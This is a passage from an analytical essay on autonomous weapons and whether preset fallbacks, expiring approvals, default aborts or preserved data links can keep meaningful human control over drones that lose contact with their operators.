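Defenders of US policy often treat control before launch as sufficient, and can cite a long history of weapons that worked this way. In 1943 US forces began using a torpedo nicknamed Fido, which homed in on the sound of German submarines. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a future air-to-air missile fired where communications don't work. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its software finds a target, after which nobody can call off the attack. In his view, people exercise the same judgement as they do with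 today's radar-guided missiles, and the only difference is a smarter seeker.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing control with command. They think meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Under "mission command", which many Western armies say they practise, a leader sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. This may suit a weapon that will lose contact, since armies developed mission command partly for troops who had to act without further orders. But a lieutenant who finds a school where the map showed a depot can abandon the plan, and a weapon may not be able to. Hepworth and colleagues judge that several principles of mission command suit machines only in some contexts.

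The scene may also change after launch. The ICRC warns that this can invalidate the original legal judgement, and that the risk grows with the area, the duration and how quickly the situation is changing. One example is the American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 15 metres a second could be anywhere within 9 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 250 square kilometres, and within four times that area after twenty.

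The other weapon, LOCAAS, was designed to search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. According to Work, it passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. Work reasonably counts this as evidence of restraint, but his claim that such weapons have worked "safely and reliably" for eight decades overlooks the Patriot shootdowns. Heavy jamming also gives commanders a stronger reason to accept the risk than the designers of LOCAAS had.

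The best reply is that limits can be tight enough that little changes before the weapon strikes. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports growing agreement that people may exercise judgement before deployment, although it argues for a minimum level of human agency. The ICRC's limits, however, would not cover most Ukrainian terminal guidance, because the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous if it only locks on to a target a person has already chosen.

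### How quickly an approval goes stale

An illustrative calculation shows how much the time limit matters. Suppose something relevant changes at the target once every 20 minutes on average, and is equally likely to change at any moment. An ambulance might arrive, or the soldiers might surrender. The chance that events have overtaken the approval after t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/20)

The table compares this with a crowded street where something relevant changes every 30 seconds on average.

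| Time since approval | Quiet track, one change every 20 minutes | Crowded street, one change every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.2% | 10% |
| 15 seconds | 1% | 39% |
| 40 seconds | 3% | 74% |
| 10 minutes | 39% | Almost 100% |

On the quiet track, a drone that finishes an attack 15 seconds after approval has about a 1 per cent chance of acting on an outdated decision, compared with 39 per cent for a drone that searches for ten minutes. A person approved both attacks and neither drone has a link, but the longer search depends far more on the scene staying the same. In the crowded street, 15 seconds of terminal guidance carries the same risk as a ten-minute search on the track.

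A long search also covers more possible targets. If the drone might strike any of ten vehicles, and their surroundings change independently at the slower rate, the chance that at least one scene has changed after ten minutes is 99 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the vehicle it actually strikes. The larger figure better reflects how hard the commander's task has become, because the ICRC's test covers every vehicle the drone might strike.

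The estimate is reliable only if changes arrive at a steady rate, but they often don't. An explosion brings rescuers, so a second drone arriving a few minutes after the first faces a much higher rate of change. Other changes, such as the end of a school day, are predictable, and a careful commander can plan around them. Some changes are temporary. If an ambulance stops and then drives away, the formula still counts the approval as overtaken.

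The idea of a single relevant change doesn't fit a crowded street, where people are always walking in and out of the danger area. Estimating how many people are likely to be there when the drone arrives would be more useful. The calculation also doesn't cover an approval that was wrong from the start. Its percentages are the chances that the decision needs another look, and some of the attacks that need one would still be lawful.

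### Aborting when contact is lost

Under a default abort, a weapon that receives no signal from its operator no longer has permission to attack. The rule is easy to state, and the operator knows what the weapon will do, which reduces the risk of mode confusion. It also protects the ambulance without requiring software that can recognise one.

The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines (US State Department text) is an old precedent. It banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, and it required torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. Similarly, ICRC (2019) notes that civilian industry standards for safety-critical robots, including autopilots and self-driving cars, require human supervision and deactivation, or a fail-safe.

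But if drones must abort by default when they lose their link, an enemy could protect a tank by jamming every drone that approached it. An army that depends on drones therefore has little reason to accept the rule. Aborting can also be dangerous, because a drone carrying explosives has to come down somewhere. The 1907 convention let states without suitable mines keep using their old ones while they converted them, and an army short of modern drones would probably want a similar concession.

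One proposal is to vary what a drone does when it loses contact according to the stage of the attack. A drone on its way to the target area could return, and one that is searching could stop looking for targets. If the pilot has already marked a target, the drone could finish the attack. Jamming near the target would then help the enemy much less, although jamming earlier in the flight would still prevent the attack.

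The approval can also expire. Suppose it lasts 60 seconds after the pilot marks a target, and the pilot marks a truck 40 seconds before impact. The drone can complete the attack even if jamming cuts the link almost immediately. But if the tracker loses the truck, the drone has only until the 60 seconds run out to find it again, and cannot keep searching the road until its battery runs down.

The stale-approval calculation suggests how long an approval might last. If m is the average time between relevant changes and p is the acceptable chance that the approval is out of date, the longest permissible time is

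t = −m × ln(1 − p)

For a 5 per cent chance, this gives about 62 seconds on the quiet track and 1.5 seconds in the crowded street. An expiring approval therefore permits some attacks without a link in open country but effectively bans them in crowded places.

The time limit on an authorisation should run from the time of the operator's picture, which may already be old when they approve the attack. *Decision Age* (2026), a study of how fresh combined sensor data is, points out that a two-second-old symbol on an operator's display looks the same as one four minutes old. It suggests dividing the age of the information by the greatest acceptable age, so that a result above one would mean the decision was out of date. The same measure could make an authorisation lapse automatically and leave a record for investigators.

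*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) tested expiring approval in a simulated swarm of drones and ground robots. The swarm could begin a mission only while it had both a threat confirmation, valid for 10 seconds, and a supervisor's authorisation, valid for 15. Repeated detections kept the confirmation valid until about 18.5 seconds after it was first issued. The researchers did 20 runs for each delay in the supervisor's decision. Every mission went ahead with a delay of 0, 5 or 10 seconds. None did with a delay of 20 seconds, because the threat confirmation had expired before the authorisation arrived.

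This is how the safeguard should work, but it means the supervisor has to decide quickly when the evidence expires quickly, and jamming may use up part of the available time before the request arrives. A commander frustrated by this could set a longer expiry, but at the quiet track's rate of change, an approval that lasted an hour would have a 95 per cent chance of being out of date by the end. *Decision Age* treats the choice of limit as a policy question, which seems right, because the software that enforces the limit cannot determine what risk to civilians is acceptable.

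### Keeping the link alive

Preserving the link avoids the choice between continuing an attack without human control and abandoning it. The army can still use its weapon, and the operator can still turn it away. Fibre-optic drones already allow this when the target is within reach of their cable. The ICRC's argument about choosing between weapons strengthens the case for preserving the link. If a unit has both fibre-optic and radio drones, and the fibre-optic drone can reach a target near civilians, the law may well require the unit to use that drone.

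A better link costs money, limits the weapon or introduces new weaknesses. Work accepts that a data link could have solved LOCAAS's problem, but says it would also have added cost and operational vulnerabilities.

A partial link may still be useful, because an abort command contains much less data than video and could get through when video cannot. The operator would then need another view of the target, perhaps from a second drone, to know when to send the command. The weapon also still needs a default behavior in case this link fails too. Preserving the link is the best option where it works, and it reduces how often the other safeguards are needed.

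### Prohibiting some weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is any whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because activating it would be like firing blind. The second is any designed or used to target people.

The case for the ban on targeting people rests on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who is a lawful target may be wounded or trying to surrender a few seconds later, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, while others take it only as a request to talk. The ICRC doubts that any target profile stored in advance could cover all these cases. It adds that large-scale use of weapons that could not recognise surrender might amount to denying quarter, the war crime of leaving no survivors. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous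 Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) also raises the concern that opaque systems would make it hard to hold operators or developers responsible.

Opponents argue that a ban could lead to more deaths. According to Work, mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and people made most of those mistakes. Better recognition software might have prevented some of them, but the figure does not compare how people and machines perform at the same task. Horowitz, who defends autonomous weapons, writes that it is easier to imagine proving that they work against ships and aircraft than against individual people. Software that warns an operator about a possible mistake could also save lives without choosing whom to attack, and the ICRC's proposed ban would not cover it.

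The proposal has poor political prospects for now, as the Geneva talks will continue until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters can answer that the treaty against anti-personnel mines greatly reduced the number of victims, even though some military powers refused to give them up. The ICRC thinks bans work best before anyone has fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers. It may already be too late for such an early ban if the Ukrainian manufacturer's account of its test near Bakhmut is accurate.

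The proposed ban would also not cover a drone that loses its link and then finishes an attack on a soldier its pilot had already marked. The drone has only locked on to a chosen target, so it falls outside the ICRC's definition. Yet the soldier could surrender during those last seconds, when nobody can stop the drone. For attacks on people, a rule based on the loss of the link would offer more protection than one based on who selected the target.

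### Whether a preset fallback can count as human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires a person to be able to intervene at the last moment. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for it.

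Tracing relies on the familiar idea that people can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it, having chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, a commander who launches a drone knowing it will lose contact can be responsible for what it does afterwards. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, applies tracking to another kind of handover, between human and automatic driving in cars.

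A drone programmed to finish its attack when the link fails will continue even if an ambulance stops beside the target truck. The ambulance is a strong reason to turn away, but the drone's behaviour does not track it. A drone programmed to abort when the link fails would spare the ambulance without detecting it. Its behaviour tracks the more general reason that no one should attack a target no human can check. But it would also abort if the target were a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

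A simple fallback can do better in a simple environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers can improve tracking by keeping a system away from situations it cannot handle. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, waited in deep water and released a torpedo at submarines while ignoring surface ships. According to Work, the risk of an unintended attack was extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Reasons to hold fire that the mine could not detect were therefore unlikely to arise. The best philosophical argument for setting limits before launch is that they can make even a fairly crude weapon responsive enough.

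The tracing condition is easier to overlook. It requires somebody to understand the fallback actually loaded on the aircraft, which the pilot at Nogales did not. If one person knows about a fault and another accepts responsibility for the attack, neither meets the condition. For example, an engineer may know that a tracker tends to slip between similar trucks but assume that pilots will allow for it, while the pilot, perhaps after half an hour's training, accepts responsibility without knowing about the fault.

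Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how responsive a system has to be and whose reasons count, so two governments could accept both conditions and still disagree about the same drone. A weapon can also meet both conditions while carrying out an unlawful attack, if its commander intended one. For a short flight to a tank in open country, a preset fallback can probably satisfy the conditions if the pilot knows what the drone will do when the link fails. It is much less likely to satisfy them over a town or on a long search, because too many things could happen that nobody programmed the drone to notice.
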